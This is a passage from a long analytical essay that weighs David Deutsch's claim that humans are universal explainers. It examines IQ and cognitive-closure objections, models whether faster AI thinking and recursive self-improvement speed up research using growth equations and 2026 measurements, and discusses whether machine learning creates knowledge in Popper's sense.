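Deutsch deliberately uses "can" in the weaker sense. He told Patel that simulating the whole universe is within the repertoire of a universal computer, although no computer could ever have enough time or memory to do it. He added that people understand computational universality only when they separate repertoire from time and memory. That separation is useful in the theory of computation, but a comparison between two minds that ignores time and memory leaves out most of what people want to know.

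Time can also turn a practical limit into an absolute one. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may have to solve a problem to preserve the conditions in which they can solve any problems. If an asteroid will arrive in ten years and working out how to deflect it would take twenty, nobody will ever solve the problem, even though it is soluble in Deutsch's sense.

Some critics reject the idea of a threshold. *The Universality Misconception in AI* (2025), a post by Axio, argues that no finite system is literally universal. It places minds on a continuum that runs from chess programs through humans to an impossible ideal explainer. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), on the same site, compares Deutsch's view to the claim that all universal computers are equally capable. These posts overstate the objection from finite memory. The ten digits can represent any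 whole number even though most are too long for anyone to write out, and people can extend their memory as needed by writing things down.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* against placing minds on a single continuum, because AI systems combine superhuman abilities with subhuman ones. A machine might therefore explain some things far better than people do without being above them on any general scale.

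### Understanding with a machine's help

Deutsch argues that people can make up for differences in speed and memory by adding more of both. But if a person has to merge with a machine to keep up, it is not obvious that the human is still the one who understands.

People already depend on equipment for much of what they know. In The Conversation's *Human intelligence*, Boudry points out that nobody can detect X-rays or gravitational waves with the senses alone, and that scientists built instruments to do it. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, argue that people can combine such aids to the mind in an open-ended number of ways. Aaronson asks in a footnote why a person who may use pencil and paper may not also use a computer, and he doubts that anyone knows what the "unaided" human intellect can do.

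What the person can do afterwards helps show whether she has understood. Someone who works out a proof on paper can usually explain it, spot a mistake in it and apply the idea elsewhere. She understands the proof, and the paper only saved her from remembering every line. If she gets a result from a machine and can only pass it on, she is in the position of the person in Searle's room. Brain implants would fall somewhere in between. If an implant gave her more memory and she used it to learn in the ordinary way, it would be odd to deny that the understanding was hers.

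The ape is a harder case because, if surgeons installed a human intellect in its brain, the result might understand quantum theory, but few people would say that the ape had learned it. The same might be true of a human who needed a new program to follow an alien's physics. Deutsch's reply therefore works only if humans never need a new program and can reach every explanation by learning with more speed and memory. This condition is the claim that humans are already universal explainers, which the appeal to augmentation was supposed to help defend.

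### Limited creativity in animals

Patel wrote in the subtitle of his 2022 essay, *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, that Deutsch's hypothesis fails because "it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". His example of a smart animal was the cat that opened a door by jumping on the handle. If the cat was creative in a limited way, human creativity might be limited too.

Deutsch attributed the cat's success to inherited programs, but Patel found it hard to imagine how a cat's ancestors could have acquired the knowledge that jumping on a metal rod opens a wooden panel. Deutsch replied that they did not need that knowledge, because a program sophisticated enough for jumping on branches could also work on a handle.

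Deutsch calls such programs uncreative because another animal would do the same in the same circumstances, but this does not separate cats from people. If a human mind is also a program, an exact copy of a person in the same circumstances would do the same thing too, apart from any effects of chance. A better test is where the knowledge came from. If cats that grew up without handles or branches could all open the door at the first attempt, the knowledge was probably in their genes. If one cat tried several methods, dropped those that failed and kept the one that worked, it learned something that was not in its genes. Followers of Deutsch would then have to say that trial and error in behaviour does not count as conjecture, perhaps because the cat has no idea why the handle works.

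A cat with limited creativity would not refute Deutsch's main claim, just as the limited range of Roman numerals does not show that the ten digits have a limited range. But it would cast doubt on his assumption that creativity is either absent or unlimited. Without that assumption, he cannot infer that humans can explain everything from the fact that they can explain something.

### Differences between people

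Patel also cited the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which between 21 and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level. He said they could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence or adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing and, if not, whether the theory of universal explainers fails.

Deutsch answered that some people have brain damage that prevents them from reading, but a group as large as 24% must differ from other people in software. By software he means everything a brain has learned or inherited as a program, including interests and values. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate to a country whose language they had never wanted to speak, and quickly learned it. He accepted that someone who thinks mainly in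 terms of pride, manliness and fear would need to learn much more than a language before studying quantum computing, but thought such a person could do it.

Patel wondered why people would choose lower-paid work and worse test results if they were capable of better. Deutsch replied that calling some jobs "cognitively demanding" assumes what is in dispute. In a society that required Mandarin for most good jobs, Hall would end up in a bad one, and people might wrongly blame his brain.

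Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly what one would find if the same people took the test on two different days. IQ tests usually have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 15 points, so these twins differ by about 8 points on average, compared with 17 for two strangers. Patel also mentioned that skull size has a correlation of about 0.3 with IQ. The psychologist Richard Haier gives similar evidence in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Richard Haier*. When people take a varied set of mental tests, one common factor, g, accounts for about half of the variation in their scores. Haier says that genes seem to influence g strongly and that nobody knows how to increase it.

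Deutsch did not dispute the correlation for twins. He suggested it might come from something researchers have not measured, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. If adults respond unconsciously to some feature of a child's appearance, identical twins would receive similar treatment in different homes. Patel objected that nobody has identified such a feature, even though parents in separate families would all have to respond to it. Deutsch thought parents could easily respond to it without noticing.

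If the twins' homes were no more alike than those of strangers, a correlation of 0.8 means that about four-fifths of the variation in scores is associated with something the twins share, such as their genes. The correlation does not show how genes affect scores. Deutsch allows that software can be genetic too, so strong inheritance is compatible with both accounts. The correlation also does not show what people could achieve in other conditions. Height, for example, is strongly inherited, yet average height rose in many countries when children ate better.

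Deutsch's idea about appearance is easier to test. If he is right, unrelated people who look alike should have similar scores. The literacy figures are weaker evidence for Patel than the twins are, because the survey tested reading in English, and a low score could reflect a lack of teaching rather than an inability to learn. A few centuries ago most people in Europe could not read, and now nearly all adults there can, without any comparable change in their genes. This supports Deutsch's view about reading, but it doesn't show whether everybody could learn quantum computing.

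Economics from the Top Down's *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* (2020) questions what IQ tests measure. It argues that psychologists take an arbitrary everyday notion of intelligence and try to measure it as if it were a universal quantity. The notion is arbitrary in the same way as our habit of saying that a person swims but a submarine does not, or that a person doing arithmetic thinks while a computer only computes. Even if the argument is right, the correlations between test scores still need an explanation.

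Deutsch's followers disagree about how much depends on this evidence. Hall holds that universality gives everyone an equal capacity to learn, so that people differ only in what interests them. Bruce Nielson, another Popperian, asks in *Episode 53* of his podcast whether experiments showing that some people learn faster would refute universality, or whether Hall's claim does not follow from it. It does not seem to follow, since two laptops can both be universal although one is ten times as fast as the other. Good evidence of differences in learning speed would refute Hall's claim but not Deutsch's claim about eventual reach. Patel, on the opposing side, attributes the differences to hardware and scale, but according to *Episode 54* he admits that this hypothesis is problematic.

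### Cognitive closure

People could all be equal in reach and still share a limit. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that humans are "cognitively closed" to the explanation of consciousness. A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that property.

Deutsch's charge that a limit on human understanding is an appeal to the supernatural does not fit McGinn. As Vlerick and Boudry describe his view, the brain produces consciousness through a natural property that another kind of mind might understand but that we cannot, much as a dog cannot understand electrons. Deutsch demands that anyone who says something is impossible explain why, and McGinn offers an explanation. He conjectures that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding laws for how the elements combine.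 He thinks consciousness is not related to the brain in that way.

Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn's evidence is mostly his own bewilderment. McGinn writes that the head spins when we try to see how grey matter could produce experience, which shows at most that no answer makes intuitive sense. The ideas that the Earth moves and that invisible organisms can kill people were once just as hard to accept, and McGinn grants that people have discovered truths in modern physics that defy intuition. To establish closure, he would have to rule out every future scientific theory of consciousness, and he hardly discusses neuroscience. Vlerick and Boudry add that they have not shown that humans can understand everything.

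In their paper with Edis, they try to shift the burden of proof to McGinn's side, which they say should show, for each alleged mystery, that no combination of aids to the mind would bring us any closer to a solution. Nobody could meet that demand, because nobody can survey all the combinations. Deutsch's side could not meet the corresponding demand either, since that would require surveying all the explanations.

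McGinn's later *Interrogative Closure* raises the more awkward possibility that we cannot even ask the right question about the mind. Children sometimes ask confused questions, such as why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday, without realising that they are confused. Adults might be doing the same when they ask how the brain produces consciousness, while believing that they are more or less on the right track. This affects Deutsch's best argument, because in Popper's account all knowledge begins with a problem, and a mind that could not form the problem would never make even a bad guess at the solution. This kind of closure also explains why nobody can give a clear example of it, since anyone who could state the question properly would not be closed to it.

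### Whether anything could refute the thesis

Patel asked Deutsch what could falsify his theory that all interesting problems are soluble. Deutsch answered that it was a philosophical theory and "could not be proved wrong by experiment". He also told Horgan, of Scientific American, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". The words "worth" and "always" make that claim hard to test.

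Sweetly Rational's *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense* criticizes the idea of universal explainers on the grounds that Deutsch's work offers no independent test for telling explanations from mimicry. If a machine produced what looked like explanations on every subject, a follower of Deutsch could always call them mimicry. Hall replied in a comment that scientific explanations should be falsifiable but that demanding this in morality or philosophy is a "grave error". The post answers that a claim about what physical systems can do must still be falsifiable, even if it is called philosophy.

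Hall is right about Popper, who used testability to separate science from other subjects and thought people could criticise philosophical theories without experiments. But then the thesis has to survive criticism by Deutsch's own standard, that a good explanation is hard to vary. Someone could vary it by moving the threshold for universality a little above humans, so that we could explain a great deal and some other beings could explain everything. Deutsch would call this change arbitrary, but it would fit everything people have explained so far.

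The claim is hard to test because it says that for every explanation there is some amount of time and memory with which a human could understand it. If someone fails to understand an explanation, that does not refute the claim, because more time or memory might be enough. *Episode 87* of Nielson's podcast discusses whether language models that nobody can fully understand refute the universal explainer hypothesis. They do not, since people may yet work out how the models produce their answers.

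A time limit would make the claim testable. One could predict that any healthy adult who wants to understand quantum computing will do so after ten years of good teaching, or that specialists will be able to follow any theory a machine discovers within a year. Experience could refute either prediction, and neither follows from universality. None of the objections refutes the claim that humans could in principle understand whatever another mind understands, but Deutsch has not established it either. Differences in speed, memory and method do rule out equality in what minds can do by a given date, for as long as those differences last. Deutsch argues that people could close any gap in speed or memory by using the same technology as the faster mind. Until they did, he could say only that they would be able to understand its discoveries eventually.

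## Whether faster computers mean faster discovery

Even if every explainer can reach the same explanations, one might reach them much sooner. A mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do a century's thinking in about five weeks. Popperians doubt that it would make a century's discoveries in that time, and they add that people could speed up their own thinking in the same way.

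### Getting stuck at high speed

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* holds that there is "no direct connection" between how fast a mind's hardware runs and how fast it creates knowledge. People don't use all their brains' computing power now, so a shortage of it can't be holding them back. A person's other knowledge matters more, as does whether some of her ideas block others. The post's example is static memes, Deutsch's term for ideas that survive by disabling people's ability to criticise them. An AI would pick up such ideas from our culture, as children do.

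The argument about unused computing power conflates capacity with speed. More capacity may not help a mind that already has some to spare, but more speed makes every step of its thinking happen sooner, including getting stuck and getting unstuck. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years, mostly in secret, on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he announced in 1993. A referee then found a gap, and Wiles needed about another year, and help from Richard Taylor, to close it. If he had thought a thousand times faster without being any cleverer, he would have gone down the same dead ends, but the original work would have taken about two and a half days and the repair about nine hours. He would still have had to wait for the referee, who worked at ordinary speed. Waiting for criticism from other people would limit a single fast mind, but a community of fast minds could criticize one another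 at their own speed.

The argument about blocked ideas is better. If a mind is making no progress, running it faster will not help. The people who gazed at the stars for thousands of generations would have learned just as little if they had thought a thousand times faster. However, an AI built today would inherit our tradition of criticism along with our taboos, so its rate of progress would not start at zero.

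The pace of discovery also depends on how people come to give up bad ideas. If they do so after enough argument, fast minds will do so sooner. But the physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. Machines that never retire might keep a bad idea for longer than we do, and a million copies of one program might share the same blind spot and be poor critics of one another. This is a good reason to expect some communities of fast minds to stagnate, but not to expect that all of them would make discoveries no faster than humans do.

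Deutsch would add that people can use the same hardware. But a scientist who uses a fast computer as a tool still reads, thinks and decides at the speed of her brain. To think a thousand times faster, she would have to run her mind on the machine, which nobody knows how to do. If people learned to do this a year after the first AGI of that speed was built, the AGI would have had a thousand years of thought by then.

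### When experiments take the time

Thinking is only part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. If they think a thousand times faster, the 80 days shrink to about two hours, but the experiments still take 20 days. The whole project goes only about five times faster, and no further gain in thinking speed could make it go more than exactly five times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied similar reasoning in 1967 to computers with many processors. If experiments take a share e of the time and thinking becomes s times faster, then

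speed-up = 1 ÷ (e + (1 − e) ÷ s)

The result depends heavily on e:

| Share of time spent on experiments | Speed-up when thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| None | 1,000 |

The calculation assumes that the fast researchers run the same experiments as the slow ones, but they might not need to. With years to think before each experiment, they could choose the most informative one or learn more from results they already have. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit using observations that astronomers had made decades earlier. Fast researchers could also run many experiments at once if they had enough laboratories. But if no surviving theory predicts the result of an experiment, they would still have to run it to find out.

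Pure mathematics needs no experiments. Mathematicians criticize a proof by checking it, and a computer can do that if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Mathematics should therefore be one of the first fields in which fast thinking speeds up discovery, and AI has recently solved famous problems in it. Theoretical computer science, code-breaking and much of software engineering are similar. At the other extreme, a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, and a plant breeder has to wait for the harvest.

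### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Even without experiments, discovery might slow down because the easy discoveries come first. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If ideas were not getting harder to find, a constant number of researchers would sustain a constant rate of growth.

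"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that the number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but that keeping up this pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers. Research on corn and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009 without making yields rise any faster. In the United States as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not account for, had slowed somewhat. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

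Patel put to Deutsch the usual interpretation of the declines, that people have already made the easiest discoveries and may eventually run out of discoveries to make. Deutsch instead blamed habits in universities, which he said had "stultified the culture" in many fields, though not all. He thought this began in theoretical physics in the 1920s, and that otherwise people might have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s. He called the declines "parochial effects" of particular mistakes, which people can undo.

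Output per researcher, the ratio Bloom and his colleagues use, falls if ideas become harder to find, but it also falls if researchers become worse at finding them, so the ratio alone cannot show which happened. The breadth of the decline counts against Deutsch, because competing companies did much of the research on chips and seeds. It is hard to see how the habits of university departments could have made Intel's engineers so much less productive.

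A better reply for Deutsch would be that the number of transistors on a chip measures progress on one problem, while a new explanation often opens up a different problem where the first gains come easily. Bloom and his colleagues studied the whole economy partly to capture such gains, and they found the decline there too. But economic growth is a poor measure of explanations, since even the detection of gravitational waves hardly affected it.

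The two accounts have different implications for machines, and these do not favour Deutsch's side. If ideas really are harder to find, they are harder for machines as well as people, but if bad habits caused the slowdown, machines that avoided those habits would find ideas more easily than the data suggest.

### A growth equation

Economists often describe this with an equation:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

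A is the stock of ideas, which economists measure by what it enables people to produce, and g is its annual growth rate. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as the stock grows.

Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply that β is about 3 for the American economy and only 0.2 for chips, if λ is 1. To keep growth steady, the economy needs eight times as many researchers (2³) each time A doubles. Chip-makers need only about 15% more each time the number of transistors doubles, but it doubled so often that they ended up with 18 times as many researchers.

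Suppose that λ is 1, β is 3 and the stock of ideas, A, is growing at 1% a year. If research effort rises tenfold and stays there, growth jumps to 10% a year. It then falls as ideas become harder to find, and returns to 1% when A³ has risen tenfold, which means A is about 2.15 times its starting level.

But the tenfold effort gets there in 30 years, while the original effort would have taken 300. Whenever λ is 1, ten times the effort reaches every level of knowledge ten times sooner, whatever β is. Diminishing returns slow down fast and slow researchers alike, so they do not remove the advantage of being fast. The assumption that λ is 1 also fits faster thinking better than it fits more researchers, because several researchers may duplicate one another's work, while one researcher who thinks faster does not. Her advantage shrinks if she has to wait for experiments.

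The equation also shows what Good's loop of self-improving machines would require. If better ideas increase research effort, so that R is proportional to A^φ, then g is proportional to A^(λφ − β). Growth speeds up as A rises if

λφ > β

Growth accelerates only if each improvement increases research effort faster than ideas become harder to find. With λ at 1 and β at 3, every doubling of A must increase research effort more than eightfold. The growth rate halves with each doubling if effort increases only fourfold, and doubles if effort increases sixteenfold. With the β for chips, an increase of more than 15% would be enough for growth to accelerate.

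### Applying the equation to AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this kind of model to AI research. In their version, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale.

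The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort that went into it had both been roughly tripling every year.
- Capability rises by about 6.5 points on the ECI each time efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7.
- The increase in research effort from one extra point on the ECI is the number nobody knows.

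Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, each point has to increase research effort by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. To reach the 15% threshold, the 16 points would have had to increase research effort roughly tenfold.

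A loop of this strength cannot sustain an acceleration by itself, but it still speeds up progress. If staff and computing power keep growing as before, the equation implies that a loop at 9% would eventually make efficiency grow more than twice as fast as it would without help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues also think the return per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

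The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the calculation above, that would mean the 16 points had multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6. The two estimates differ so much because nobody outside the companies has good data on how much AI adds to research.

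Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop as it runs. AI researchers have to run experiments too, and these need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models. Faster thinking alone would not speed up these experiments, though more chips would. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but have not found a clear answer.

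AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that one free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary burst from a gain like this a "growth spurt". They expect any acceleration to come first in work that computers can check quickly, such as software and mathematics, and it might not spread to the rest of the economy.

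Revenue could strengthen the loop, because more capable AI models bring in more money for companies to spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a fuller version of their model but do not yet have the figures to test it.

### Measurements from 2026

AI progress has sped up. In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*). It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

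In November, the evaluation organisation METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic let METR see internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop a further acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty".

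The blogger nostalgebraist, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's speedup may instead come from training methods that OpenAI adopted earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have had only one. This is a serious rival to METR's explanation, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to choose between them.

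*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), provides a different kind of evidence. It gives figures for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to solve problems and be useful. The measure, log-perplexity, reflects how improbable the model rated each new piece of text on average, so lower is better.

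In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines for METR to the log-perplexity of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The models go back to GPT-3.5, released in 2022. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models are gaining capability seven times as fast. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out the second stage of training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being nearly three years apart, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. He also reports, but doubts, the philosopher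 Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

Even if the change is real, AI speeding up its own development may not be the cause. LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and had computing power to spare for larger models. On this account, both sides are partly right. More computing power did not help much while researchers were stuck, as a Popperian would expect, but it helped them catch up very quickly once they had the missing ideas.

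The amount of machine thinking available is growing much faster than any human workforce. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates for Epoch AI that the amount of work the world's AI chips could do by running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling about every month.

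If λ is 1 and β is 3 in the growth equation, research effort that rises 4.6-fold every year could support growth of about 66% a year in the stock of ideas. American research effort has grown by roughly 4% a year since the 1930s, which supports growth of about 1.4%. So even if ideas are getting much harder to find, research effort could grow fast enough to compensate. But the calculation assumes that agents can do everything researchers do, that companies use all of them for research, and that nobody has to wait for an experiment.

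So far, the gains in research have been much smaller than the gains in activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures use different starting points, but we would expect a gap like this if writing code had been only part of the work.

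### Physical limits

The equation can produce infinite growth in a finite time, which is physically impossible. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer at this limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second on 20 watts, the power a brain uses. By a common estimate, the brain's neurons send each other around 10¹⁵ signals a second. One signal may be equivalent to many bit erasures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that physics allows machines far more efficient than brains.

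A finite universe might also limit total computation, but Deutsch told Patel that his worldview "is not affected" by whether it does. Any such limit is probably far too remote to hold back research this century.

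## Whether machine learning creates knowledge

Nobody knows how to write rules for recognising a face, so programmers give a learning program many labelled photographs, and it adjusts itself until it can label new ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as "in essence, automated induction". If Popper was right that induction is impossible, these programs either work in some other way or do not gain knowledge.

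### Deutsch's "Creative Blocks"

In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for Aeon, Deutsch argued that research on AGI had made no progress in sixty years, largely because researchers thought that minds derive theories from repeated experience. In an abridged version for the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He thought researchers might be missing only one idea, but that they could not begin to look for it without Popper's theory of knowledge.

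The essay also argues that programmers cannot specify new explanations in advance, a point readers discuss in the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Someone who writes a program to convert temperatures can say beforehand which outputs are correct. But if she wants a program to explain dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity holds galaxies together, any explanations she lists as acceptable will not be new, because she has already thought of them. She could instead breed programs and keep those that come closest to passing for human in conversation, but Deutsch replied that an automatic judge would need the ability she was trying to produce.

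One reader suggested that a program could generate hypotheses at random and check them against the data. Another answered that this would take far too long unless the program could tell which failed hypotheses were closer to the truth. A better objection to Deutsch is that natural selection produced human minds without a thinking being to judge the results. Deutsch does not rule out repeating this, so even on his view, a process without understanding might produce a mind that has it. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he considered evolving AGIs from ape-like programs in a virtual world, and objected that success would involve vast suffering.

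"Creative Blocks" appeared ten years before ChatGPT, so its claim about a lack of progress does not cover today's models. But in 2019 Deutsch repeated the complaint that updating credences produces no new guesses, and argued that researchers who wanted an AGI would have to stop training programs towards a fixed objective. Nearly all machine learning today trains programs that way.

### How a network learns

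A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers called weights. A formula with a single weight, w, can show how training works. Suppose it predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by w, and the training data contain a 2-kilometre journey that cost $6. Training starts with an arbitrary guess, w = 1.

1. It predicts a fare of 1 × 2 = $2.
2. It measures the error. The prediction is $4 too low, and the square of this is 16.
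3. It calculates how the squared error would change if w changed slightly. The slope is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so a higher w would reduce the error.
4. It corrects w by a small multiple of the slope. If the multiple is 0.1, w rises by 1.6 to 2.6.

The program then repeats the steps. Its next prediction is 80 cents too low and the one after that 16 cents too low, and w soon settles very close to 3. Engineers call this method gradient descent. A large language model has billions of weights, and in the first stage of training it predicts the next piece of a text instead of a fare, but the steps are the same.

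The program found the value 3 itself, but a person decided that fares should be proportional to distance. Suppose the city actually charges $4 plus $1 a kilometre. A 2-kilometre journey still costs $6, but the program will predict $30 for a 10-kilometre journey that costs $14. More examples would reveal the error, but the program could not correct it because no value of w can represent a fixed charge. A larger network could represent the charge, although people would still have chosen which formulas it could represent.

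*Practical machine learning is learning on small samples* (2025) argues that training selects a hypothesis that fits the examples, and that induction comes in only when someone applies the hypothesis to new cases. A Popperian could describe that last step as a conjecture that new cases will resemble the old ones, which the next case might refute. David Miller, Popper's co-author on a theorem about probability, similarly holds in *Machine Guessing I* that even the use of a rule for generating conjectures is conjectural.

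Popper, whom Masrani quotes in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, thought that machines could learn in this limited way. He imagined balls rolling out of a pipe, with steel ones always arriving in threes. A machine with detectors and counters could find this regularity and so "learn from experience". But it would succeed only because its builders had given it a world in which counting works. Popper denied that anyone could find out by induction whether the real world is like that.

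### Nielson and Elton's account, and Masrani's reply

"Creative Blocks" inspired Bruce Nielson to take a master's degree in AI, according to the notes to his podcast episode *Deutsch's "Creative Blocks"*. He later tried to explain how machine learning could succeed if Popper was right. In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) distinguish two meanings of "induction". Baconian induction is supposed to justify universal laws by observation, and they agree with Popper that it does not exist. Statistical induction, which uses a sample to estimate how common something is, does exist, but it produces useful rules of thumb and no explanations. A sixteenth-century European could have taken a random sample of local swans and found that all were white. To learn that the sample was misleading, he would have needed the idea that colour might depend on location, because the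 black swans were in Australia.

Nielson and Elton then argue that most AI algorithms work by variation and selection. They take this idea from Donald Campbell, who extended Popper's account of science to all growth of knowledge. In one of Campbell's examples, a single-celled paramecium meets an obstacle and tries different directions until it finds a clear one. Nielson and Elton find the same process twice in deep learning. Gradient descent tries one set of weights after another, and engineers try different training settings.

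The comparison is loose, because gradient descent calculates a direction from the slope, whereas the paramecium has to try several. Nielson and Elton allow for this by counting variants that a process generates "by any means". They also identify exceptions, including a formula that finds the best straight line through a set of data in a single calculation. With the taxi fare, this amounts to dividing 6 by 2 to get 3. They conclude that Campbell may have been wrong to think that all knowledge comes from variation and selection.

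Masrani replied that machine learning had never conflicted with Popper. Hume's argument does not prevent people from finding and using patterns in data. A hospital can assume that this December will resemble the last few and hire nurses accordingly, even though the assumption is strictly false. Masrani sees machine learning as a tool that finds such patterns but does not produce theories.

Masrani also thought that Nielson and Elton's scheme would fit almost any algorithm. One of their exceptions was the naive Bayes classifier, which might sort emails by calculating one score for "spam" and another for "not spam". But the classifier then keeps the higher score, so he could easily redescribe it as conjecture and selection. He also objected that the argument was circular. Nielson and Elton had defined "knowledge-creation" as the improvement of variants, so any program that improved variants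 would create knowledge by definition.

Nielson answered that he had been testing Campbell's theory and believed he had found counterexamples to it. He said he did not want to show that most AI algorithms create knowledge. Elton accepted all of Masrani's criticisms and said he hoped for a theory of intelligence that would combine Popper with Bayes. Still, the paper presents variation and selection as the key to why deep learning "creates knowledge", so Masrani's reading was reasonable.

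Masrani is right about the circularity, but he comes close to the opposite mistake of denying by definition that machine learning can create knowledge. That denial follows if knowledge comes only from conjecture and criticism, and fitting patterns never counts as either. Popper used the word "knowledge" more broadly, and applied his scheme of conjecture and criticism even to species, which don't understand anything.

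### Falsifiability and the VC dimension

Popper's ideas have a closer counterpart in the mathematics of machine learning. If a program could fit any data, the fact that it fits the data it has is no reason to trust its predictions, just as a theory that rules nothing out has no content for Popper. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis devised a measure of this flexibility, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compares it with a measure that Popper published in 1934.

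Given points on a sheet of paper, each labelled plus or minus, one theory is that a straight line can separate the pluses from the minuses.

- The VC dimension is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the theory fits them however they are labelled. A line can separate the corners of a triangle under any labelling, but no arrangement of four points has this property. On a square, for example, no line works if diagonally opposite corners have the same label. The VC dimension is therefore 3.
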